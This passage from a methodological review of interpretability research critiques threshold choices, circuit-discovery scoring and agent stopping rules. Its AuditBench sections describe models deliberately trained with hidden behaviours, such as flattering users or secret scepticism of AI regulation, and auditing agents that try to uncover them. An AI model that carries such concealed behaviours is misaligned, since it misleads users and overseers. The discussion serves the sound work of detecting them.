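It is also unclear how much the grouping affects the final list of features. The main text describes comparing prompts by their language labels, so the grouping would not affect the tests, but the appendix describes testing for features that mark each group, so poor groups could produce poor features. Running the discovery stage at several cut-offs and comparing the resulting lists with the Jaccard index would show how much the final list depends on the cut-off.

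A language model judge then screens the features that pass, and it rejects nearly all of them:

| Language family | Features found | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 |
| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 |
| Germanic | 753 | 30 |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 |

The judge keeps 69 of 8,353 features. Semitic languages go from having the most features before screening to the fewest after it, so the choice of filter changes the comparison here. The judge's standard probably matters more than the statistical cut-offs, and the sensitivity analysis doesn't vary it either.

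### Tuning and reporting on different data

Researchers often choose a cut-off by trying several and keeping the one that works best, which is another case of picking the best of N. If luck contributed to the winning cut-off's result, its score on the same data will overstate how well it works.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, took a step towards avoiding this. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and had an agent try to uncover the behaviour with different tools. One tool lists the SAE features that are active while the model reads a set of prompts. The listed features are often unrelated, so Claude Haiku 4.5 rates how well the features at each token fit a common theme, and the tool discards tokens that score below 0.4.

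The researchers chose 0.4 after trying 11 cut-offs from 0 to 1. Lower values let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens. They tested the cut-offs on 12 models that were set aside for developing tools and covered six of the 14 behaviours. Another language model judged whether the remaining features were strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. The researchers didn't measure how often the agent succeeded at each cut-off, because full agent runs are expensive.

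The reported results cover all 56 models, including the 12 development models used for tuning, so the final test is not fully separate from the tuning. The paper's main example of the SAE tool helping is one of these 12, a model that is secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs without the tool and in eight of 16 with it, but the cut-off may suit this model unusually well.

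Tuning on some of the test models should have made the SAE tool look better, so this overlap can't explain why the tool helped little on any type of model. The indirect way of choosing the cut-off is a more likely problem. Features that a judge recognises as evidence may not help an agent that doesn't know what to look for, so another cut-off might have worked better for the agent. The paper's results for each model make it possible to deal with the overlap by reporting the eight untouched behaviours separately.

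Poorly chosen settings can also make a whole type of tool look useless. In AuditBench, agents did worse when they had a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty, but this result was specific to one implementation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version with a different steering method and new data for finding the honesty direction. On AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents, agents found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours with the rebuilt tool, compared with 35–39% with the original and 42–44% without steering.

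Fixing cut-offs in advance prevents researchers from tuning them on the test data to favour their own method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) preregistered two cut-offs for screening 13 AuditBench models. Each model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over an ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the paper's method for uncovering hidden behaviours worked on all seven. That result applies only to models with strong, easily triggered behaviours.

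A cut-off fixed in advance can still be arbitrary, so it helps to report which results are close to it. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of benchmark checks outside interpretability, calls its cut-offs "engineering choices" and reassesses its ten results at other values. When the researchers moved one cut-off from 0.02 to 0.01 or 0.05, the only borderline case was a result of 0.012.

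## Setting up automated circuit discovery

Circuit discovery also depends on a cut-off, because the pipeline scores every edge in a model and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Researchers first choose how to score an edge and how to combine its scores from many prompts. Different choices can produce circuits that share very few edges. Some of this variation is estimation error, which more data or a better scoring method can reduce. But the circuit can also differ because researchers have changed the question they are asking, or because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

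### Scoring one edge

In the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI), the first prompt x is the "clean" one and the second prompt x′ is the "corrupted" one. The metric M is the model's preference for "Mary", usually its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". With activation patching, an edge's score S is:

S = M(x) − M(x, with the edge's value from x′)

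If patching lowers the metric from 3.0 to 2.1, the edge scores 0.9. Méloux and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.

Patching gives the exact effect of an edge for one pair of prompts, but each edge requires a separate run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring them all on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million patched runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces these runs with an estimate:

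S ≈ (a − a′) × ∂M/∂a

Here a and a′ are the edge's values on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∂M/∂a is how fast the metric changes with a at the clean prompt. An edge carries a list of numbers, so the program computes this product for each number and adds the results. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges.

EAP assumes the metric changes at a constant rate between an edge's clean and corrupted values, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an edge's value until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the value is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at the clean prompt is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

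EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) measures the gradient at many points between the two prompts and uses the average:

S ≈ (a − a′) × average of ∂M/∂a along the path

If the edge's value rises steadily in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3, or 1, which is correct. A variant called clean-corrupted needs less compute because it averages the gradients at the two ends only, but it would give 3 × 1/2, or 1.5. EAP-IG itself has two versions, one that moves gradually between the inputs and one that moves gradually between the activations inside the model.

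EAP's estimate also fails with KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use task-specific metrics.

### From scores to a circuit

The pipeline next combines each edge's scores across the dataset, usually by adding or averaging them. Both give the same ranking, but the median can give a different one. Suppose edge A scores 0.9, 0 and 0 on three prompts, and edge B scores 0.2 on all three. A has the higher sum, but B has the higher median. Using the median therefore favours edges that matter on a typical prompt over edges whose large total effect comes from a few prompts.

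Adding scores across prompts can also hide an edge. If an edge raises the metric by 0.4 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, its total score is zero. Most pipelines take the absolute value only after adding the scores, so they would leave this edge out.

The pipeline then keeps either the edges that score above a cut-off or a fixed number of top edges. A fixed number makes circuits easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the metric. The final size can still differ, since the pipeline usually removes edges that no longer connect to anything. This clean-up can magnify small changes. If a component's only outgoing edge falls just below the cut-off, the pipeline also removes every edge leading into that component.

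*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes an earlier method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which scores and selects edges in the same step. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. If removing an edge increases the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves it out. Otherwise, ACDC puts it back. A larger τ therefore gives a smaller circuit.

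ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so the order of testing can affect the result. For example, if two edges do the same job, removing either one might increase the divergence by 0.01, while removing both increases it by 0.50. With a threshold of τ = 0.05, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, but with τ = 0.005 it keeps both. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting and report one case in which it affected their results.

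For one GPT-2 small task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. It was less successful on IOI, where it found the manual circuit's "negative" heads, which push against the correct answer, only at very small thresholds. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", the ACDC paper, concluded that the method was very sensitive to its settings and metric.

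### Choosing what replaces the other edges

To test a finished circuit, researchers usually leave its edges alone and replace the values everywhere else, a step known as ablation. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original behaviour that remains. For IOI, the standard formula is:

faithfulness = 100 × average metric with the circuit / average metric with the full model

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in the test of a circuit's faithfulness. They include whether to replace whole components or single edges, which value to insert, and whether to make the replacement at every position in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies compared in the paper used the same combination of choices.

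The hand-made IOI circuit originally had a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100% and below 0% using other reasonable combinations of measurement choices. Replacing edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and replacing values at every position lowered it. The combination that best matched the original researchers' hypothesis replaced edges and treated positions separately, and its median score was well over 100%.

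The order of averaging and dividing also affects the percentage. Suppose the full model's metric is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Both average 2.05, so the formula gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%.

Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer built directly from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. That edge counts as necessary if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three discovery methods had appeared to fail on this model because they inserted values from other inputs while the reference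 circuit assumed zeros. Once the two matched, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of this instability. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI and two other tasks. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model must choose a verb that matches a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, it must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first.

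When every edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly on the indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than tasks, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The variation in exact scores reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt. The extra variation with EAP comes from the approximation.

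These figures describe single prompts, but circuits depend on scores averaged over many prompts. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. An edge far above the cut-off would then almost always stay in the circuit. Noisy scores change the circuit substantially only if many edges are close to the cut-off, a few prompts have extreme scores, or the dataset is small.

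The researchers then ran the pipeline with EAP-IG on their 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets for the same task and on paraphrased prompts:

| What changed | Model-task pairs | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap dataset | 8 | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 8 | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5 | 0.799 | 0.150 |

All three averages are below the 0.8 that the researchers tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. But the rows cover different tasks, because SVA had no paraphrase test. On the five pairs that appear in all three rows, the mean Jaccard index is 0.43 for bootstrap datasets, 0.75 for new ones and 0.80 for paraphrases. The respective mean errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15.

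The averages also include a perfect overlap score for GPT-2 small's SVA circuit, which means little because the circuit has only one edge with the standard settings. Without this circuit, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

The gap between the bootstrap and new-dataset rows is surprising, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data of the same size and kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts better than it survives sampling noise. But for IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, the average error was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with new ones, which is far too large a gap for resampling alone to explain. The new datasets may have been larger or more uniform, or contained prompts that were easier for a small circuit to handle. The 0.561 is therefore good evidence that the original datasets gave unstable circuits, but it may not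 apply to other datasets for the same tasks.

On IOI, the Llama models' circuits were less stable than GPT-2 small's. Their bootstrap circuits had mean Jaccard indices of 0.39 and 0.34, compared with 0.67 for GPT-2 small. However, the Llama circuits were often very small, so a single edge had a large effect on the index.

### How much circuits change with the settings

The most dramatic result comes from changing the settings while keeping the data fixed. For Greater-Than on the instruction-trained Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven circuits with a 28-edge reference, which they call the median circuit. The sizes and Jaccard indices determine how many edges each circuit shares with it:

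| Score | Aggregation | Replacement value | Edges | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Dataset mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Mean for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
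| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |

Changing both the aggregation and the replacement value lowers the overlap to 0.086, and most of the disagreement comes from the aggregation. When only the replacement value changes, the overlap falls to 0.571. The smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, so this drop comes only from their difference in size. Then switching the aggregation from the sum to the median removes most of the shared edges.

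The same two changes left GPT-2 small's 20-edge IOI circuit unchanged, so 0.086 is a severe case rather than a typical one.

For IOI on the ordinary Llama model, the clean-corrupted circuit contained all seven edges of the reference circuit, but the Jaccard index between the two was only 0.016 because the clean-corrupted circuit had 448 edges. A user would learn more about this pair by counting the missing reference edges.

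For the instruction-trained Llama, the seven circuits had 10 to 33 edges on Greater-Than and 3 to 12 on IOI. The circuits for its third task also fell within 3 to 33 edges. These are tiny fractions of the model's edges, so even a modest overlap between circuits is unlikely to be chance. In GPT-2 small, for example, two random 20-edge circuits would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.0003.

Circuits found with different settings may also share a stable core of edges. Changing many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 70% of the circuits, and the most common one appeared in 91.5%. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so losing one of these seven edges lowers it as much as losing a minor one.

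Six of the seven circuits in the table have an error of 0.19 or 0.20, even though their edges differ. The model may have several ways of doing the task, or the circuits may be equally bad. On IOI, five circuits for the same model, with between 3 and 12 edges, all had an error of 0.69. Their answers differed from the full model's on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so they can hardly count as alternative explanations. Running the same test on an empty circuit would show whether the selected edges contributed anything.

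Méloux and colleagues also varied the corruption. Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits and their errors changed with the amplitude. The Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits were much more alike than others. This may be because medium noise removes the important information in some runs but not in others.

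Unlike a random seed, the noise amplitude determines what kind of edge the method looks for. With weak noise, it finds the edges that respond to a slight disturbance, and with strong noise, it finds those that matter when most of the input is unusable. A researcher who changes the amplitude from 0.05 to 2 should therefore expect a different circuit, even with perfect measurements.

### A score with less noise

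Some of the instability comes from EAP-IG itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which takes account of when an edge's value changes along the path. Divide the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one into K steps, and let aₖ be the edge's value and gₖ the gradient at step k. The two scores are:

EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

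CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP multiplies each gradient by how much the edge's value changes during that step. The two scores are identical if the value changes by the same amount at every step.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which they differ. The output is the sum of two branches, and the input moves in three equal stages:

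| Stage | Branch 1: movement | Branch 1: gradient | Branch 2: movement | Branch 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 moves most when it has no effect. Its true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 2/3, and branch 2 contributes 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies branch 1's total movement of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, which gives 10/9. Branch 2 still scores 1, so EAP-IG puts the branches in the wrong order. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too high, which doesn't affect the order.)

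Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a simple sum like this. Language models also add their components' outputs together, but later components transform the result, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a real model.

They tested CEAP on the same three tasks, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each sentence template and for many circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. This is evidence that part of EAP-IG's instability comes from its approximation, although four sets give only a rough estimate of the difference.

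The steadier circuits weren't consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges to reproduce the model's behaviour for nearly all SVA templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were mixed. The researchers note that both methods score edges while the whole model is running normally. Testing a circuit replaces the values outside it, so the remaining edges no longer affect the output through the paths that determined their scores.

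### Different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues also found variation between prompts that no scoring method should remove. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits across templates. For SVA in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

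The model therefore seems to handle different sentence structures differently, even when a person would call them the same task. Averaging over all templates mixes these circuits, and the result depends on how many prompts come from each template. This could explain part of the variation across the bootstrap datasets, if their mixtures of templates differ. For Greater-Than, the circuits changed gradually with the year in the prompt rather than forming such neat groups.

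A circuit found on one subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompt can favour the wrong verb form on another. In one pair, the first prompt began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.224.

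The borrowed circuit failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues conclude that it pushed the model in the opposite direction, but it may have done nothing useful. Everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, where the other verb form is correct, so an empty circuit would probably also give a negative figure.

The researchers argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This goes further than their evidence. Different templates could still share a small set of important edges, and a circuit that covers the common templates may be good enough for some purposes. But a circuit found on one template can't support a claim about the whole task without tests on others.

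Circuits still varied across templates in models trained to have mostly zero weights. On a task about closing quotation marks in Python code, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense one. On a task about "else" and "elif", both models averaged 0.39. Making the models sparser increased the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few components for different purposes.

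### Extreme errors on single prompts

A circuit can look reasonable on average and terrible on individual prompts. When Miller and colleagues calculated faithfulness separately for each IOI prompt, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Much of this comes from the formula. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

Q is the change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts. When the full model's Q is close to zero, even a small difference between it and the circuit's Q produces a very large U. For example, if Q is 0.500 for the model and 0.400 for the circuit, the difference is 0.1 and U is 0.1/0.500 = 0.2. If Q is 0.005 for the model and 0.105 for the circuit, the difference is still 0.1, but U is 0.1/0.005 = 20.

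The results on real prompts match this. U was usually highest where the model's Q was tiny, while the plain gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where Q was large. On one prompt, U was 0.267 for a 31-edge circuit and about 80 for a larger one, so adding edges can make the score for a single prompt much worse.

Dividing by a small number is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a strong effect, a few edges contribute most of it, while a weak effect is spread over more edges, so a circuit of the same size misses a larger share. Wu and colleagues call this "selective contribution scaling".

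They recommend adding up Q over the whole dataset before dividing, which stops prompts with tiny effects from dominating, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel. In the two-prompt example earlier, this method gives a perfect score even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. The average absolute gap avoids both problems because it involves no division and counts every error as positive. A small gap can still matter when the full model scores one answer only slightly above the other, so reporting how often the circuit's answer differs from the full model's also helps.

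### Noise, changed questions and equally good answers

When two runs produce different circuits, the first thing to check is whether they used the same replacement value, noise amplitude and mixture of templates, since changing any of these changes what the circuit has to explain. Switching from the sum of an edge's effects across prompts to the median also changes this, because an edge can have a large total effect without mattering on most prompts. More data will not make circuits from different setups agree, since each may be correct for its own setup.

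If two circuits differ even though the question is the same, the next possible cause is estimation error. Sampling noise shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so a researcher can repeat the analysis with four times as many and see whether the circuits become more alike. More prompts do not correct a bad gradient approximation, so EAP and EAP-IG, which approximate the effect of an edge in different ways, can disagree even on an unlimited dataset. Exact patching would resolve the disagreement, and it becomes practical if researchers use it only for the edges near the cut-off, which are the most likely to move in or out of the circuit.

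Sometimes circuits differ even after all error has been removed. If two edges do the same job, a circuit with either one can reproduce the behaviour, and the test gives no reason to prefer one. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one answer. To demonstrate it convincingly, researchers need to show that both circuits work well on the same new prompts with the same replacement values, and much better than an empty circuit.

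Méloux and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 small, some sets of bootstrap circuits fell into separate clusters of high and low overlap. This would happen if the pipeline were switching between a few equally good circuits, but a handful of edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern. They therefore do not claim that their results prove non-identifiability.

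## Setting iteration limits and stopping rules for agents

Circuit discovery ends once the program has scored every edge and applied the cut-off, but an interpretability agent can always run another experiment and revise its explanation. Its builders must therefore decide how many explanations it starts with, how many tests it runs per round, when it stops and which explanation counts as the answer. Several studies report that revising helps, but in the most detailed results, the stronger models' initial explanations ranked best about as often as chance would predict.

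### The loop and its settings

*SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) gives an example of what extra rounds can achieve. Neuronpedia described one feature of the language model Qwen3-4b as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The paper's agent, also called SAGE, wrote test sentences with "won't" and "don't", found that the feature stayed inactive, and settled on a much narrower explanation, the ending of "can't". An agent that tested only "can't" would have accepted the broad description and stopped.

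Most agents propose, test and revise explanations in the same loop. The table compares SAGE's settings with those of two agents from earlier sections. For InterpAgent, it covers only how the agent explains features, not how it searches for them. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, explains what activates a feature, how the feature changes the model's output and how the two are connected.

| Setting | InterpAgent | SAGE | DAFI |
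|---|---|---|---|
| Starting explanations | One, written in a single pass | Four | One for each of the three parts |
| Tests per round | 24 prompts | One text for each explanation still in play | New prompts or interventions for the parts that failed |
| Limit | Four revisions | A maximum number of turns, and three final reviews | Ten rounds |
| Reasons to stop early | The same explanation stays on top, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new tests find no further counterexamples | The agent has accepted or rejected every explanation | All three parts pass, or a new kind of repair brings no progress |
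| Final answer | The best average rank on seven scores | A summary of the accepted explanations | The best round |

A single paper can give several values for one setting. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando mention five rounds as an example and use up to four in their experiments, while their published prompts default to three. The prompts also set different stopping targets, 80% accuracy on the tests and 85% confidence according to a language model critic. Running these prompts unchanged would not repeat the published experiment.

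### InterpAgent's results by round

For each feature, InterpAgent starts with a one-shot explanation based on the passages that activate the feature most. The same language model then revises it up to four times. The system ranks all the explanations on each of seven scores, including detection, fuzzing and a language model judge's rating, and averages the ranks. These are the percentages of Gemma 2 features for which each explanation came first:

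| Language model and layer | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
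| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count a win for any revision as a win for refinement. By this count, refinement wins for about 80% of features with Gemini and Claude and 64% with GPT-4o mini, and they conclude that it consistently beats one-shot explanation. (The 64% gives both layers equal weight. Across all 1,600 features, it is 61%.)

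But four of the five candidates are revisions, so if the five explanations were interchangeable, refinement would win for 80% of features by chance. This baseline is not from the paper, which doesn't compare its win rates with any chance level.

The original explanation ranked first for 10 of 60 features with Claude, where chance would give 12, and for 62 of 300 with Gemini, where chance would give 60. With GPT-4o mini, it ranked first about 620 times, compared with 320 expected by chance, so a typical revision by this model was probably worse than the explanation it replaced.

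The table also doesn't support the paper's claim that improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. Only Gemini's wins tend to come that early. With GPT-4o mini, the first of the five revisions was the least likely to win.

The first of two assumptions behind the 20% baseline is that every feature had five candidates, the original and four revisions. If the loop stopped after two revisions, the original would win a third of the time by chance. Early stopping was probably uncommon, though, because the fourth revision won for 13% to 23% of features, and it could win only if the loop got that far.

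The second assumption is that the revisions resemble each other no more than they resemble the original. If all four were so alike that they always scored the same, there would effectively be two candidates, and the original would win half the time by chance. The original winning only 20% of the time would then be evidence of real improvement. The right baseline could therefore be anywhere between 20% and 50%, depending on how strongly the revisions' scores are correlated.

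Claude's 60 features are too few to reveal a modest improvement from revision, but Gemini's 300 are enough. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, and each revision had a 60% chance of beating the original in a direct comparison, the original would still come first for 13% of features. Gemini's results fit 20% much better than 13%, while Claude's can't distinguish between the two.

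### Noise in the ranking

One published example suggests that the revisions' scores vary a lot even when their wording barely changes. The feature in that example responds to informal French, but the one-shot explanation mentions only knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions mention French, which looks like a real improvement.

The order of the revisions looks much more like noise. The second and third both describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but Cohen's d was 2.53 for one and −0.72 for the other. Here, d compares the feature's activation on prompts that should activate it with its activation on prompts that shouldn't. The agent writes new test prompts for each explanation, so the result depends on the prompts as well as the explanation. The published values of d and p are consistent with groups of only six prompts, which would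 give d a standard error of about 0.6 or more.

Averaging seven ranks reduces this noise less than it might seem, because two of the seven scores, the p-value and Cohen's d, are not independent. With n prompts in each group, the t-statistic behind the p-value equals d × √(n/2), so a lucky set of prompts improves both scores. Ranking also discards the size of differences, so a lead of 0.01 on one score can cancel a deficit of 0.50 on another.

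Other scores reward the wrong thing or are too easy to earn. Detection uses five activating and five non-activating passages, so ties are common. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both got perfect detection and fuzzing scores. The system flagged the feature as having several meanings. That may be right, but the test may also be too weak to separate a good description from a bad one. In the fuzzing test, the program marks one or two random tokens in an activating passage. The explanation scores higher the more often the scorer agrees that those tokens caused the activation, so a vague explanation could do well.

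The stopping rule requires the top explanation's average rank to improve by less than 0.5. If the same explanation stays on top, this requirement is always met unless the system rescores its old explanations, because a new candidate can push an existing explanation down the ranking but never up.

Comparing each feature's first and last explanations on fresh passages would show whether refinement helps. The test should use the last revision even if an earlier one scored higher, and the scorer should not know which explanation is which. If the two are equally good, each should win about half of the comparisons. About 200 features would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

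A second comparison would show whether testing and revising improve the explanation, or whether making several attempts is enough. The language model could write five independent one-shot explanations, and the same ranking could pick the best. If that explanation did as well as the agent's on fresh passages, the gain would come from choosing among several candidates, as in the previous section on thresholds. This control is cheap, since a one-shot explanation by GPT-4o mini costs $0.0002, compared with $0.0061 for InterpAgent's full loop.

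### More starting explanations in SAGE

SAGE provides better evidence that an agent can beat one-shot explanation, because one of its two measures uses held-out passages. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on ten features from each of four layers in three language models. They used GPT-5 in every role, including for the one-shot method.

Predictive accuracy is the average correlation between predicted and actual activations on the held-out passages. SAGE scored higher in 11 of the 12 layers and tied in the other, with an average gain of 0.07. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation, that strongly activate the feature. It rose by 0.28 on average. SAGE tests its explanations in much the same way while revising them, so a larger gain on this measure was likely, and the smaller gain in predictive accuracy is more convincing.

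Han and colleagues also varied the number of starting explanations:

| Starting explanations | Predictive accuracy | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.648 | 26,500 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 26,500 |
| 15 | 0.667 | 31,500 |

They call limits of 10 and 15 iterations "statistically equivalent" but report no significance test, repeated runs or error bars. If rerunning the agent changed a feature's score with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference in mean score between two settings would have a standard error of 0.013 with 120 features and 0.045 with ten. Even the rise of 0.016 from 5 to 10 iterations could therefore be chance.

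The token counts can't all be right either. The paper says that five explanations used the fewest tokens but gives the same figure for ten, so the number of extra tokens needed for ten is unknown. It recommends ten as the default, but its main experiments used four, which the comparison leaves out.

### When DAFI stops

DAFI stops when its explanations reach fixed targets. At least 80% of the prompts that should activate the feature must activate it, and at least 80% of similar prompts that should not activate it must leave it inactive. The output explanation needs a score of at least 0.5, and a language model judge must rate the explained connection at least 4 out of 5.

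*From Input to Output* reports an average of 2.92 rounds across 250 features. DAFI needed at most two rounds for 145 features and reached the ten-round limit for only 8. The number of features that met every target rose from 20 to 200.

Since 50 features still failed and only 8 reached the limit, DAFI must have stopped early on at least 42. A higher limit could help with at most 8 features, so the rule for stopping early matters more here than the limit.

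DAFI returns the best round instead of the last, which protects it from bad revisions. The weaker of the two input results was lower than in the first attempt for 0.4% of features, the output score for 5.2% and the connection score for 6.4%. Scores can still fall because DAFI ranks a round that meets every target above one with a higher individual score. These percentages don't show how often a single revision made things worse, because DAFI discards most of those rounds.

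The share of features that pass also depends heavily on the targets. Here are the percentages that would pass if one target changed after the runs had finished:

| Target changed | Lower target | Target used | Higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both input results | 80.0 (at 0.7) | 80.0 (at 0.8) | 49.6 (at 0.9) |
| Output score | 80.8 (at 0.4) | 80.0 (at 0.5) | 62.8 (at 0.6) |
| Connection score | 80.0 (at 3) | 80.0 (at 4) | 16.4 (at 5) |

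Many explanations only just pass because DAFI stops once they do. With a higher target it would have kept going, so the right-hand column probably underestimates what DAFI could achieve. The 80% pass rate is how often it reached these targets, and it should not be compared with the pass rate of an agent with different targets.

Stopping at the first pass also favors lucky results. The published input results are consistent with using five prompts of each kind, so an explanation needs at least four of five correct for each kind. An explanation that is right for only 60% of prompts has an 11% chance of passing in one attempt, but a 70% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The actual bias should be smaller, because attempts on the same feature are not independent and an explanation must also meet the other targets. Testing the final explanation on new prompts would remove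 this bias.

The judge also affects when DAFI stops, so some runs would have ended earlier or later with a different one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the explanations. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the final results, it agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions for output and 80.4% of those for the connection.

DAFI also needs fewer rounds as it works on more features, because it stores successful repairs and reuses them. On 50 held-out features, the average fell from 4.00 rounds to 2.42 after DAFI had worked on 120 others, while the pass rate rose from 58% to 92%. Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore need to know which features DAFI had already explained.

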